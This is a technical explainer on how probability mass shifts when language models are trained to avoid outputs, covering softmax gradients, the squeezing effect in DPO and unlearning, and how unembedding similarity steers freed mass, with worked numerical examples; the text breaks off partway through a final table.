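# Where probability mass goes when language models are trained to avoid outputs

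## What it means to train a model away from an output

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could follow a given prompt. Most training raises the probability of text that developers want. Some training instead lowers the probability of text they don't want, such as a memorized phone number or a wrong answer. The probabilities always sum to one, so lowering the probability of some text raises the probability of other text. Researchers call the share of the total assigned to an output, or to a set of outputs, its probability mass.

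Training a model to prefer one answer over another can shift probability mass to an unexpected third answer. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to prefer "No" over "Never", and within a few steps "Yes" had become much more likely.

### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network condenses the text so far into a vector, the hidden state. It multiplies the hidden state with a second vector that it stores for each token, the token's unembedding, and the product is that token's logit: a raw score, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the sum,

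$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because of the shared denominator, no token's probability can change alone.

Suppose someone lowers the logit of "Never" from 2 to 0 in a four-token vocabulary and holds the other three logits fixed.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
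|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 | 0.644 | 3 | 0.810 |
| Never | 2 | 0.237 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.087 | 1 | 0.110 |
| Perhaps | 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.040 |

The probability of "Never" falls by 0.197, and the others gain that amount in proportion to what they already had, each growing by about 26 percent. In real training, a step changes parameters that affect all the logits, so the scores of "No", "Yes" and "Perhaps" change too and the split is no longer proportional. The probabilities still sum to 1, so the others' combined gain equals the drop in the probability of "Never".

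A whole response gets its probability by multiplication:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_k$ is its $k$-th token, and $y_{<k}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. Nearly all of this literature works with log-probabilities because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

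*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) pictures a model as a placement of mass on a tree. Every node is a string, every branch adds one token, and two models with the same vocabulary share the same tree and differ only in how they spread the mass over it. The picture is useful here because conservation holds at every fork as well as over the complete responses. Mass can leave an unwanted sentence at its last word, in which case it ends up on a near copy, or at its first word, in which case it could end up almost anywhere. (There is a small technical condition. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the probabilities of finite strings sum to one only if the model eventually stops writing with probability one; otherwise some mass leaks to text that never ends. The usual model families meet the condition.)

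Eliminating a single long response usually frees almost no probability mass. For example, a 100-token response whose tokens average a probability of one half has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Memorized text can be an exception, since a 200-token passage predicted at 0.99 per token has a probability of 0.13. But mass moves on a visible scale mainly because an update changes parameters that all strings share. After a given prefix, it can shift the next-token probabilities by tens of percentage points, which changes the probability of every response that begins with that prefix.

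### What the losses specify, and what they leave open

Training works by lowering a number called the loss, so the loss determines what training can "see". The simplest way to push text down is gradient ascent (GA). In the notation of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{FG}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

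where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{FG}}$ is the forget set, the examples the model should unlearn, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. Ordinary training minimizes the same quantity with a minus sign in front. Flipping the sign means that every step lowers the log-probability of the forget text, and an update that does this to a given output is a negative gradient.

The GA loss depends only on the probability of the forget text. Suppose training lowers the probability of "Never" to 0.04 in the toy vocabulary. The loss is the same whether the other 0.96 goes to "No", goes to "Yes", or is split evenly among the three remaining tokens. Developers usually add a second term that keeps a retain set likely, meaning data on which the model's behaviour shouldn't change. This term protects the model's behaviour on other prompts, but it doesn't specify what should follow the prompts in the forget set.

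Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call this kind of training untargeted because how the model will respond on the forget set "is unknown". Targeted training instead trains the model towards a stated reply, such as "I don't know". Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about untargeted training in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*. For example, when asked about hazardous biology after unlearning, their models produced strings of comment marks or repeated the letter "n".

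Models with the same forget loss can differ in how much they have forgotten. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They used several unlearning methods to remove one class, and matched each method's forget loss to that of a network retrained without the class. The matched networks still differed widely in their output distributions and in how often they named the forgotten class, and they could all be far from the retrained network. A language model has far more possible outputs than the classifier's ten, so language models with the same forget loss should be able to differ at least as easily.

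Preference training names something to move towards as well, which ought to help. Each example holds a prompt and two responses, the chosen one, which a human or an AI judge preferred, and the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_w - m_l)\big)\right].$$

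Here $m_w$ is the log-probability of the chosen response (the "winner") under the model in training, minus its log-probability under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before this training. The term $m_l$ is the same difference for the rejected response (the "loser"), so the two terms measure how far each response's log-probability has moved from its reference value. $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the set of preference pairs, and the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. Each update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, and this push weakens as $m_w - m_l$ grows. Zhang and colleagues obtained negative preference optimization (NPO) by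 dropping the chosen response from this loss.

The DPO loss depends only on how much the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has changed from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.40 and the rejected one 0.20. One trained model gives them 0.60 and 0.03, and another gives them 0.04 and 0.002. In both, the ratio has risen from 2 to 20, so the DPO loss is identical. The first model leaves 0.37 for all other responses, slightly less than the reference model's 0.40, while the second leaves 0.958. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities doesn't change the loss. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as having one equation for two unknown probabilities.

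There is a reasonable objection to this. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from a reinforcement learning objective whose solution fixes the probability of every response, labelled or not:

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

with $r$ the reward of a response and $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the total one. On paper, then, the destination is not open at all. The trouble comes from the data. A real dataset holds a pair or so per prompt, and the loss compares only those. Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a regularizer that doesn't, and showed that the standard version estimates the regularizer from the labelled responses alone. When they restored it over all possible responses, every unlabelled response kept the same ratio to its reference probability wherever an optimum existed.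 That is the proportional split of the toy table again. The full regularizer is too expensive to compute, so their practical method lumps the unlabelled responses together and treats them as one. Their total is easy to get, since it is one minus the labelled mass. How it divides among them is the hard part.

Training on more comparisons doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated robot push with only twelve possible outcomes, so they could track all of the probability mass. They started with a language model that already predicted the outcomes accurately and trained it on truthful comparisons, using a loss equivalent to DPO with $\beta = 1$ and a constant reference. Between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability moved to outcomes that never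 occurred in the given situation. An outcome wins a comparison if it is closer than its rival to what happened, so an outcome that never happens can still win. The loss had a definite optimum, which the researchers computed before training, and it predicted where the model ended up. A control loss that accounted for the comparison rule kept the misplaced mass at or below 1.4 points. The study covers one task and one small model, but it shows that a loss can specify where the mass should go and still move it to the wrong outcomes, which is a different failure from leaving the destination unspecified.

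### Where developers use it

Unlikelihood training was an early way to train a model away from an output. To reduce repetition, *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) added a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ on the probability $p$ of tokens that had already appeared in the text. It combined this penalty with the ordinary loss on the correct next token, so the training objective specified which token should gain probability as well as which tokens should lose it.

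Gradient ascent on its own came into use for removing memorized text. Privacy law lets people demand deletion of their personal data, but retraining a large model for each request costs far too much. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) therefore negated the training objective on passages the model could reproduce. They reported little or no damage to the general abilities of the larger models they tried.

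The other uses are part of the standard training sequence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a sequence in which a model first learns to predict text, then imitates demonstrations, then undergoes preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. Negative gradients first appear in preference tuning. Safety training often takes the same form, with a refusal as the chosen response to a dangerous request and a compliant answer as the rejected one. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and the update can lower the probability of failed attempts. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final stage of this kind that uses a variant of the GRPO algorithm.

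These uses differ in whose text the model learns to avoid. On-policy data consists of responses that the model itself generates and a judge or a program labels. Off-policy data comes from elsewhere, such as a fixed dataset that people or other models wrote. Reinforcement learning is mostly on-policy, while DPO can be either. The original DPO recipe samples both responses from the reference model, so the data is on-policy at the first step and becomes less so as training changes the model. Many current pipelines use other models' text instead. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes deliberately making rejected responses worse to sharpen the contrast.

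A response that the model has just generated probably had a fair amount of probability mass that training can move elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland (2025) point out in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that off-policy responses are likely to come from regions where the model puts little probability. A clumsy answer from a much weaker model may have almost none. Lowering its probability further frees almost no mass, but it still changes the shared parameters, which changes the probabilities of other responses.

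### Candidate destinations

Ren and Sutherland tracked a range of responses during DPO, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses, and found that none gained probability. They asked, "Where has the probability mass gone?" There are six main candidates for where it goes. The first describes an output's rank before the update, and the others describe what the output is or where it comes from, so they overlap and one experiment can support two of them at once.

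- The model's current favourite, meaning whichever output was already the most likely apart from the one under suppression.
- Near paraphrases: "No" with a space in front of it, or the memorized sentence with one word changed.
- Unseen responses, which appear nowhere in the training pairs. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that mass moves here whenever the chosen and rejected responses lose probability on balance. Conservation makes that nearly a tautology, and it leaves the quality of those responses open.
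- Opposites, as when "Yes" gains from a contest between "No" and "Never".
- Gibberish, such as the comment marks that Liao and colleagues recorded.
- Correct alternatives, which is what developers are counting on when they penalize a wrong answer and supply no right one.

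## One negative update on a softmax: the squeezing effect

In the toy vocabulary, lowering only the logit of "Never" by hand raised the probabilities of the other three tokens in proportion to their existing values. A training step instead follows the gradient of the token's log-probability, which has a component for every logit in the vocabulary. Suppressing one token can therefore make most of the others less likely too, while the token that was already most likely gains the probability they lose.

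The calculation below covers a single position in the text and treats its logits as free parameters, although in a real network they depend on shared weights. This isolates the effect of the softmax.

### What one step does to every token

Let $y$ be the token that training suppresses. Its log-probability is

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The derivative of this with respect to the token's own logit is $1 - p_y$. With respect to any other logit $z_j$ it is $-p_j$. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_y$ subtracts $\eta$ times the derivative from each logit, so

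$$\Delta z_y = -\eta(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq y).$$

The suppressed token's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. Ren (2025) gives the intuition in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. A softmax probability shrinks if its numerator falls or its denominator grows. The denominator is a sum of exponentials, so it responds most to an increase in the largest logit. If the suppressed token's logit is −10 and the most likely token's is 10, raising the larger logit is an efficient way to lower the suppressed token's probability.

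A higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because the denominator has grown as well. To first order, the change in a token's log-probability is the change in its logit minus the average change over all logits, weighted by probability. That average is $\eta(S - p_y)$, where

$$S = \sum_k p_k^2$$

is the sum of the squared probabilities. Subtracting it gives

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \eta\,(p_j + p_y - S) \quad (j \neq y), \qquad \Delta \log p_y \approx -\eta\,(1 - 2p_y + S).$$

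So another token gains only if its probability $p_j$ exceeds $S - p_y$, where $S$ is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. This chance is close to zero when the model spreads its mass over many tokens and close to one when a single token has nearly all of it. The threshold is therefore high when the model is confident and the suppressed token was already unlikely.

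### A worked example with four tokens

For a four-token vocabulary with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, $S = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.0081 + 0.0001 = 0.5382$. The table gives the first-order changes for two targets, in units of $\eta$. A token's change in mass is its change in log-probability times its probability.

| Token | Log-probability, suppressing the 0.01 token | Mass | Log-probability, suppressing the 0.70 token | Mass |
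|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.172 | +0.120 | −0.138 | −0.097 |
| 0.20 | −0.328 | −0.066 | +0.362 | +0.072 |
| 0.09 | −0.438 | −0.039 | +0.252 | +0.023 |
| 0.01 | −1.518 | −0.015 | +0.172 | +0.002 |

When training suppresses the 0.01 token, a token needs a probability above 0.5282 to gain mass, and only the favourite has one. To first order, with $\eta = 1$, the favourite gains 0.120. The suppressed token supplies 0.015 of that, and the other 87 percent comes from the two bystanders, which the update didn't target. Computed exactly, the same step changes the distribution to 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002, so the favourite gains about ten times the mass that the suppressed token started with.

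When the update suppresses the 0.70 token, every other token gains probability, because $p_y$ is larger than $S$ and the bar is below zero. This always happens when the target is the most likely token, because $S$ is a weighted average of the probabilities and can't exceed the largest of them. The split still isn't proportional. The 0.20 token gets 75 percent of the freed mass, although it holds only 67 percent of the remaining 0.30.

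### Why the freed mass is not shared in proportion

It is easy to assume proportional sharing. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, do so in an appendix on why unlearning by gradient ascent can leave a synonym of the forgotten word in place. They argue that the objective mainly lowers the target's logit and leaves the gaps between the other logits alone. If $t$ is the target and $s$ the synonym, the synonym should then end up at

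$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

once the target is gone. The formula follows from the premise, but gradient descent doesn't satisfy the premise. The step raises each remaining logit by $\eta$ times its own probability, so the gaps between them widen. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$ other than the target, the ratio after one step is exactly

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \frac{p_i}{p_j}\, e^{\eta (p_i - p_j)}.$$

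Whichever token was ahead pulls further ahead. The effect also compounds, because a larger lead produces a larger push at the next step. Here is what happens when training suppresses the 0.70 token five times in a row with $\eta = 1$:

| Steps | Suppressed token | Runner-up | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
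| 2 | 0.438 | 0.409 | 0.140 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.593 | 0.154 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.778 | 0.131 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.899 | 0.079 | 0.005 |
| Proportional sharing, target gone | 0 | 0.667 | 0.300 | 0.033 |

For the first few steps the mass spreads out, roughly as intuition suggests. Then the suppressed token becomes unlikely, the probability another token needs in order to gain rises, and the third and fourth tokens start to lose mass. By the fifth step both are below where they started, and the token that began second has 0.90 of the total. Repeating the update therefore turns suppression of the most likely token into suppression of an unlikely one.

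This doesn't weaken the practical warning from Zhai and colleagues. They assume that the synonym is the runner-up, and in that case the gradient step moves even more probability to it than their formula does. But the softmax gradient depends only on probabilities, so if the runner-up is an unrelated word, that word gains the most.

*SPS* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, makes a similar mistake when deriving the squeezing effect. It lowers only the penalized token's logit and concludes that mass concentrates on the most likely token. But this is the same change made by hand in the toy vocabulary, and it raises every other token's probability by the same factor, so none of them loses any. The squeezing comes from the $+\eta p_j$ terms, which the derivation leaves out.

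### Lowering the probability instead of its logarithm

Gradient ascent, as defined earlier, lowers $\log p_y$. A method could lower $p_y$ itself, and the choice matters a good deal for unlikely tokens. By the chain rule, the gradient of $p_y$ is $p_y$ times the gradient of $\log p_y$. Every change in the formulas above keeps its sign and shrinks by the factor $p_y$:

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\, p_y\, p_j, \qquad \Delta \log p_j \approx \eta\, p_y\,(p_j + p_y - S).$$

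*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) both derive the product $p_y p_j$ when explaining squeezing in reinforcement learning. In the four-token example, the factor $p_y$ reduces the favourite's gain from suppressing the 0.01 token from $0.172\eta$ to $0.0017\eta$, but weakens the push on the 0.70 token by only 30 percent. The most damaging case, a strong push against a token the model would hardly ever write, therefore shrinks automatically.

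With the logarithm, the push on the target's own logit is $\eta(1 - p_y)$, which approaches its maximum as the token's probability approaches zero. Training on the model's own outputs can weaken this effect. The model samples a token of probability 0.01 about once in a hundred tries, so on average the push is multiplied by $p_y$ again. With a fixed dataset, the push does not shrink in this way, because the dataset contains the same rejected text however improbable it becomes under the model.

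*Anchored Policy Optimization* describes the updates to low-probability alternatives as negligible. This is true of their logits, which barely rise, but their probabilities can still fall substantially, as they do for the 0.20 and 0.09 tokens above. This happens because the favourite's rising logit increases the softmax denominator they share.

### The guarantees and the trends

Ren and Sutherland named the squeezing effect and proved its basic properties in a slightly richer setting. They keep the hidden state fixed and train only the final layer, which maps it to logits. The logits move exactly as in the free-parameter calculation, but with $\eta$ multiplied by the squared norm of the hidden state. A larger learning rate or a hidden state with a larger norm therefore amplifies the effects described below.

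Two of their results hold for any starting distribution and any step size. The suppressed token always becomes less likely, and the most likely of the remaining tokens always becomes more likely. The threshold gives a quick check of the second claim for small steps. Write $p_*$ for the probability of the most likely remaining token. No other remaining token exceeds $p_*$, so $S \le p_y^2 + p_*(1 - p_y)$, and therefore

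$$p_* + p_y - S \;\ge\; p_y\,(1 - p_y + p_*) \;>\; 0.$$

Ren and Sutherland describe three trends in how the other tokens change. Likely tokens tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the squeezing effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the target is less likely. All three trends follow from the threshold $S - p_y$, which a token's probability must exceed for the token to gain. The threshold rises as the distribution becomes more peaked and falls as the target becomes more likely. With $V$ equally likely tokens, $S$ is $1/V$ and every remaining token gains the same amount. In a peaked distribution with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01, 0.009 and 0.001, suppressing the last token raises the log-probability of the first by only $0.02\eta$, because its probability is already close to 1, and lowers those of the middle two by about $0.95\eta$ each.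 A step of $\eta = 1$ would remove more than 60 percent of the probability of each of those two tokens.

Language models behave more like this last case than the flat one. Their vocabularies often contain more than 50,000 tokens, but only a few are reasonable at a given point.

Ren and Sutherland illustrated the trends with a classifier of 50 classes and random weights. Suppressing one class in a nearly flat distribution spread its mass evenly over the other 49. They then used a distribution with most of its mass on classes 5 to 11. Suppressing class 11, the most likely, moved mass mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the unlikely classes almost unchanged. Suppressing class 42, which had a probability of about $10^{-5}$, raised class 11 sharply and lowered all the others, including classes 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated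 DPO*, repeated these cases and found the same concentration when the suppressed class was already unlikely.

### Looking for the missing mass in DPO

The theory suggests where the mass goes in DPO. Off-policy rejected responses probably lie in low-probability regions, which Ren and Sutherland call valleys. Suppressing these responses should then lower the probability of nearly every token except those that were already most likely.

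To test this, they trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. The training set held 5,000 preference pairs, drawn from Anthropic-HH, a set of human judgements on assistant dialogues, or from UltraFeedback, a set with AI judgements. They picked 500 of the training prompts as probes and wrote or collected a range of responses for each. Besides the chosen and rejected responses, the range included:

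- rewordings of both by ChatGPT, some keeping the meaning and changing the form, others keeping the form and changing the meaning;
- the answer the model gave before any fine-tuning;
- good answers to unrelated questions;
- a random English sentence about as long as the chosen response;
- the words of the chosen response in scrambled order.

The range of probes matters because nobody can track every possible response. If mass had moved from the rejected response to its paraphrases, or to fluent but irrelevant text, one of these probes should have detected it.

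During ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, many of the related probes rose at first and declined later. Under DPO, no tracked type of text gained probability over training as a whole, though the chosen response rose briefly in some runs. The rejected response fell faster than its rewordings, the chosen response fell more slowly than its own, and rewordings of the chosen response fell less than rewordings of the rejected one. This order makes sense because the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one also affect similar text, to a degree measured by a kernel. But that effect can't explain why scrambled words and unrelated sentences fell so quickly as well.

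The researchers then looked at the model's most probable token at each position. The summed log-probability of these greedy tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, or passes over the data. For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen response, which it trains on directly, from about −130 to −90. If the response were 100 tokens long, the rise in the greedy tokens' sum would take the probability of a typical greedy token from about 0.32 to about 0.53.

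This is good evidence that the next-token distributions became more peaked, as squeezing predicts, but it doesn't show that any particular response gained the missing mass. The greedy tokens come from teacher forcing. At each position, the researchers fed the model the prompt and the beginning of the *chosen* response, recorded the top next token, and then continued with the chosen response's next token. The model never saw the sequence of top tokens as a prefix, and that sequence may not even be grammatical. A model generating freely would continue from its own top tokens and could produce a very different response.

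The measurement also differs from the theory because the guarantee concerns the token that led before the step, while the researchers picked the favourite afresh at each checkpoint. Their curve would therefore also rise if a new token overtook the old one and became dominant. They tried to plot the mass left over for all other tokens too, but the values were too small for the computer's number format, so they had to extrapolate part of that curve.

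Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of fine-tuning on chosen responses. More fine-tuning made the probabilities of the tracked responses fall faster once DPO began. This fits the theory in two ways, since longer fine-tuning makes the distribution more peaked and also leaves the rejected responses at lower probability. The experiment can't show which matters more.

Later measurements confirm the pattern in some models but not others. On Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH, Mouiche and Bahi found that DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 and of rejected ones by 26.35, while raising that of the greedy tokens by 5.85. On the same data, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of about the same size. With UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. All of these models use a softmax, so the softmax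 alone can't determine how much squeezing training produces. The rest must depend on how peaked the model is, how unlikely the rejected responses are and how updates spread between texts.

Mouiche and Bahi also tested the role of the valley more directly. They changed the DPO loss so that a rejected response contributes less once its tokens become unlikely. On Pythia-410M, chosen responses then gained 1.17 instead of losing 11.90, and unrelated responses lost 1.42 instead of 27.55. This supports the idea that most of the decline comes from pushing down responses that are already improbable. However, the test is confounded, because the change also keeps the loss from levelling off and so prolongs the upward push on the chosen response.

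### Fine-tuning on both responses first

If unlikely targets cause the trouble, a developer can make them likelier before suppressing them, as Ren and Sutherland propose. The usual recipe fine-tunes a model on chosen responses and then runs DPO. Theirs fine-tunes on both the chosen and the rejected responses, and leaves DPO unchanged. This raises the probability of the rejected responses, so DPO starts from something closer to the 0.70 column of the worked example than to the 0.01 column.

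The log-probabilities changed as predicted. When DPO began, the log-probability of the greedy tokens dropped sharply, presumably because the rejected response was now among the model's most probable responses. It ended well below where it did under the usual recipe, and the log-probabilities of the other tracked responses declined more slowly.

To see whether the answers improved, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B in both ways for two epochs on Anthropic-HH, then ran the same DPO on each model. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two models' answers to 1,000 test questions. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model fine-tuned on both responses.

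| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The modified model was slightly worse before DPO, as one would expect after training on dispreferred answers, but better after it. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge. With about 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is roughly 0.016, so Claude's 0.52 after two epochs is compatible with a tie, while the results after four epochs are clearly above one half under both judges. The researchers excluded degenerate answers, such as endless repetition, which they found to be less common in the modified model, so the table probably understates its lead. But the modified model was also fine-tuned on twice as many examples, which could explain some of the benefit.

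The remedy seems to protect unrelated responses more reliably than it protects the chosen one. When Mouiche and Bahi tried it on Pythia-410M, unrelated responses lost 20.27 instead of 27.55, but chosen responses lost 12.20, slightly more than the 11.90 under the usual recipe. Making the rejected response more likely at the start doesn't stop DPO from pushing it back into the low-probability valley, just as the token that started as the most likely in the five-step table ended up as the second least likely.

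### When a positive update accompanies the negative one

So far the calculation has contained only a negative gradient, whereas DPO always pairs it with a positive one. This makes a larger difference than it might seem. Suppose training raises token $w$ and lowers token $l$ at the same position, with equal strength. The positive step lowers every other logit by $\eta p_j$ and the negative step raises it by the same amount. The two cancel, which leaves

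$$\Delta z_w = +\eta, \qquad \Delta z_l = -\eta, \qquad \Delta z_j = 0 \ \text{ for all others}.$$

Every bystander's log-probability now changes by the same amount, $-\eta(p_w - p_l)$. In the four-token example, raising the 0.20 token and lowering the 0.01 token reduces the log-probabilities of the 0.70 and 0.09 tokens by $0.19\eta$ each. There is no squeezing, because the most likely token loses probability too.

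Ren points out this cancellation and argues that it rarely lasts beyond the first few words. If the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe", the model predicts the second word of each from the same context. After that, the prefixes differ, so no positive gradient in the same context offsets the negative gradient on "believe". Squeezing can then build up over the rest of the rejected response.

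That restores the effect, but along the *rejected* response. Ren and Sutherland measured the greedy tokens along the chosen response, where DPO applies a positive gradient. For those tokens to gain as much as they did, updates in one context must have affected another through the network's shared weights, which the free-logit calculation leaves out by design.

Razin and colleagues' experiment with "No" and "Never" shows the same limit in a simpler form. Both answers are single tokens in the same context, so the cancellation is complete. If the logits were free, training would change the probability of "Yes" by the same factor as that of every other token besides "No" and "Never". In the trained model, however, the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. The softmax can't explain this because it doesn't distinguish "Yes" from any other token with the same probability.

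## How similarity between outputs steers the mass

Training a model to prefer either "No" or "Never" over the other can make "Yes" more likely, because the network computes all three logits from the same weights. An update meant to change one logit also changes the others, by amounts that depend on how the model represents each token.

### Three factors in every update

Ren and Sutherland write the effect of a training step as a product of three factors. Suppose the model trains on a token in context $u$, meaning a prompt plus any text before the token. To first order in the step size $\eta$, its predictions in a context $o$ change by

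$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u).$$

The left side has one entry per token in the vocabulary. The residual $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in context $u$. For ordinary training on token $y$, it equals $\pi(\cdot \mid u) - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a one at $y$ and zeros elsewhere. A negative gradient reverses the sign of $G$. The kernel $K$ is a matrix that measures how much a change to each logit in context $u$ also changes each logit in context $o$. An entry is large when the two logits depend strongly on the same weights. The softmax term $A = I - \mathbf{1}\pi(\cdot \mid o)^\top$ converts logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting their probability-weighted average from each one.

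The free-logit calculation is the special case where $o$ and $u$ are the same context and $K$ is the identity matrix, so an update to one logit does not change the others. In a real network, the kernel depends on what the model has learned.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the kernel with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for that image and also for images of 9s, which look similar. Training on 9s likewise raises the probability of "9" for images of 4s, so after many updates the network gives the label "9" an unusually high probability on those images. The same happens with 5 and 3, and with 8 and 5. The analysis assumes that the relative strength of these influences stays fairly stable during training.

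### Why the softmax alone cannot lower the chosen token

If both responses in a DPO pair are single tokens that follow the same prompt, the squeezing effect cancels, as in the free-logit calculation. In the present notation, the two residuals share a kernel and combine into $e_l - e_w$, where $w$ is the chosen token and $l$ the rejected one. The update reduces to

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x) \approx c\,A\,K\,(e_w - e_l),$$

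with $c$ a positive number that combines the step size and the DPO weight. With free logits, the chosen token's log-probability changes by $c(1 - p_w + p_l)$, which is never negative.

Razin and colleagues proved that if a model's hidden state stays fixed while its unembeddings train, the chosen token can't lose probability at any point in training. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* for a model that spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens. A fall in the chosen token's probability must therefore come from changes in the hidden state, which the network computes from weights that all tokens share.

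Razin and colleagues use their proof to argue that squeezing can't fully explain why chosen responses become less likely. Their objection is decisive for single-token responses but weaker for longer ones, where the cancellation soon ends.

### How the unembeddings decide who gains

Write $v_i$ for the unembedding of token $i$ and $h$ for the hidden state, so that the token's logit is $v_i \cdot h$. Raising the logit of "No" moves $h$ towards the unembedding of "No", and lowering the logit of "Never" moves $h$ away from the unembedding of "Never". The net movement is along the difference

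$$d = v_w - v_l.$$

This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points the same way as $d$. If the unembeddings stay fixed, each token's log-probability changes by

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx c\,\Big(v_i \cdot d - \sum_k p_k\, v_k \cdot d\Big).$$

A token gains probability if its alignment with $d$, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, exceeds the probability-weighted average. Razin and colleagues derived that, among the tokens that are neither chosen nor rejected, those best aligned with $d$ gain the most in log-probability.

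The rule applies to the chosen token too, so "No" falls if its own alignment is below average. Razin and colleagues rearranged its rate of change to show the causes:

$$\frac{\Delta \log p_w}{c} \approx (1-p_w)\|v_w\|^2 + p_l\|v_l\|^2 - (1-p_w+p_l)\, v_w \cdot v_l - \sum_{z \neq w,l} p_z\, v_z \cdot d.$$

The first two terms push the chosen token up. The third pushes it down when the two unembeddings point in similar directions, and the last pushes it down when high-probability bystanders align with $d$.

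A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this works. Let the first coordinate stand for negation and the second for mildness. "No" has the unembedding (1, 0.2), "Never" has (1, −0.5) and "Yes" has (−0.5, 1). Their probabilities are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. "No" and "Never" agree on negation, so that coordinate cancels and $d = (0, 0.7)$. The update can only make the model milder, and the mildest token is "Yes". With the unembeddings fixed and $c = 1$, the first-order changes are:

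| Token | Alignment with $d$ | Change in log-probability | Change in mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.14 | −0.032 | −0.027 |
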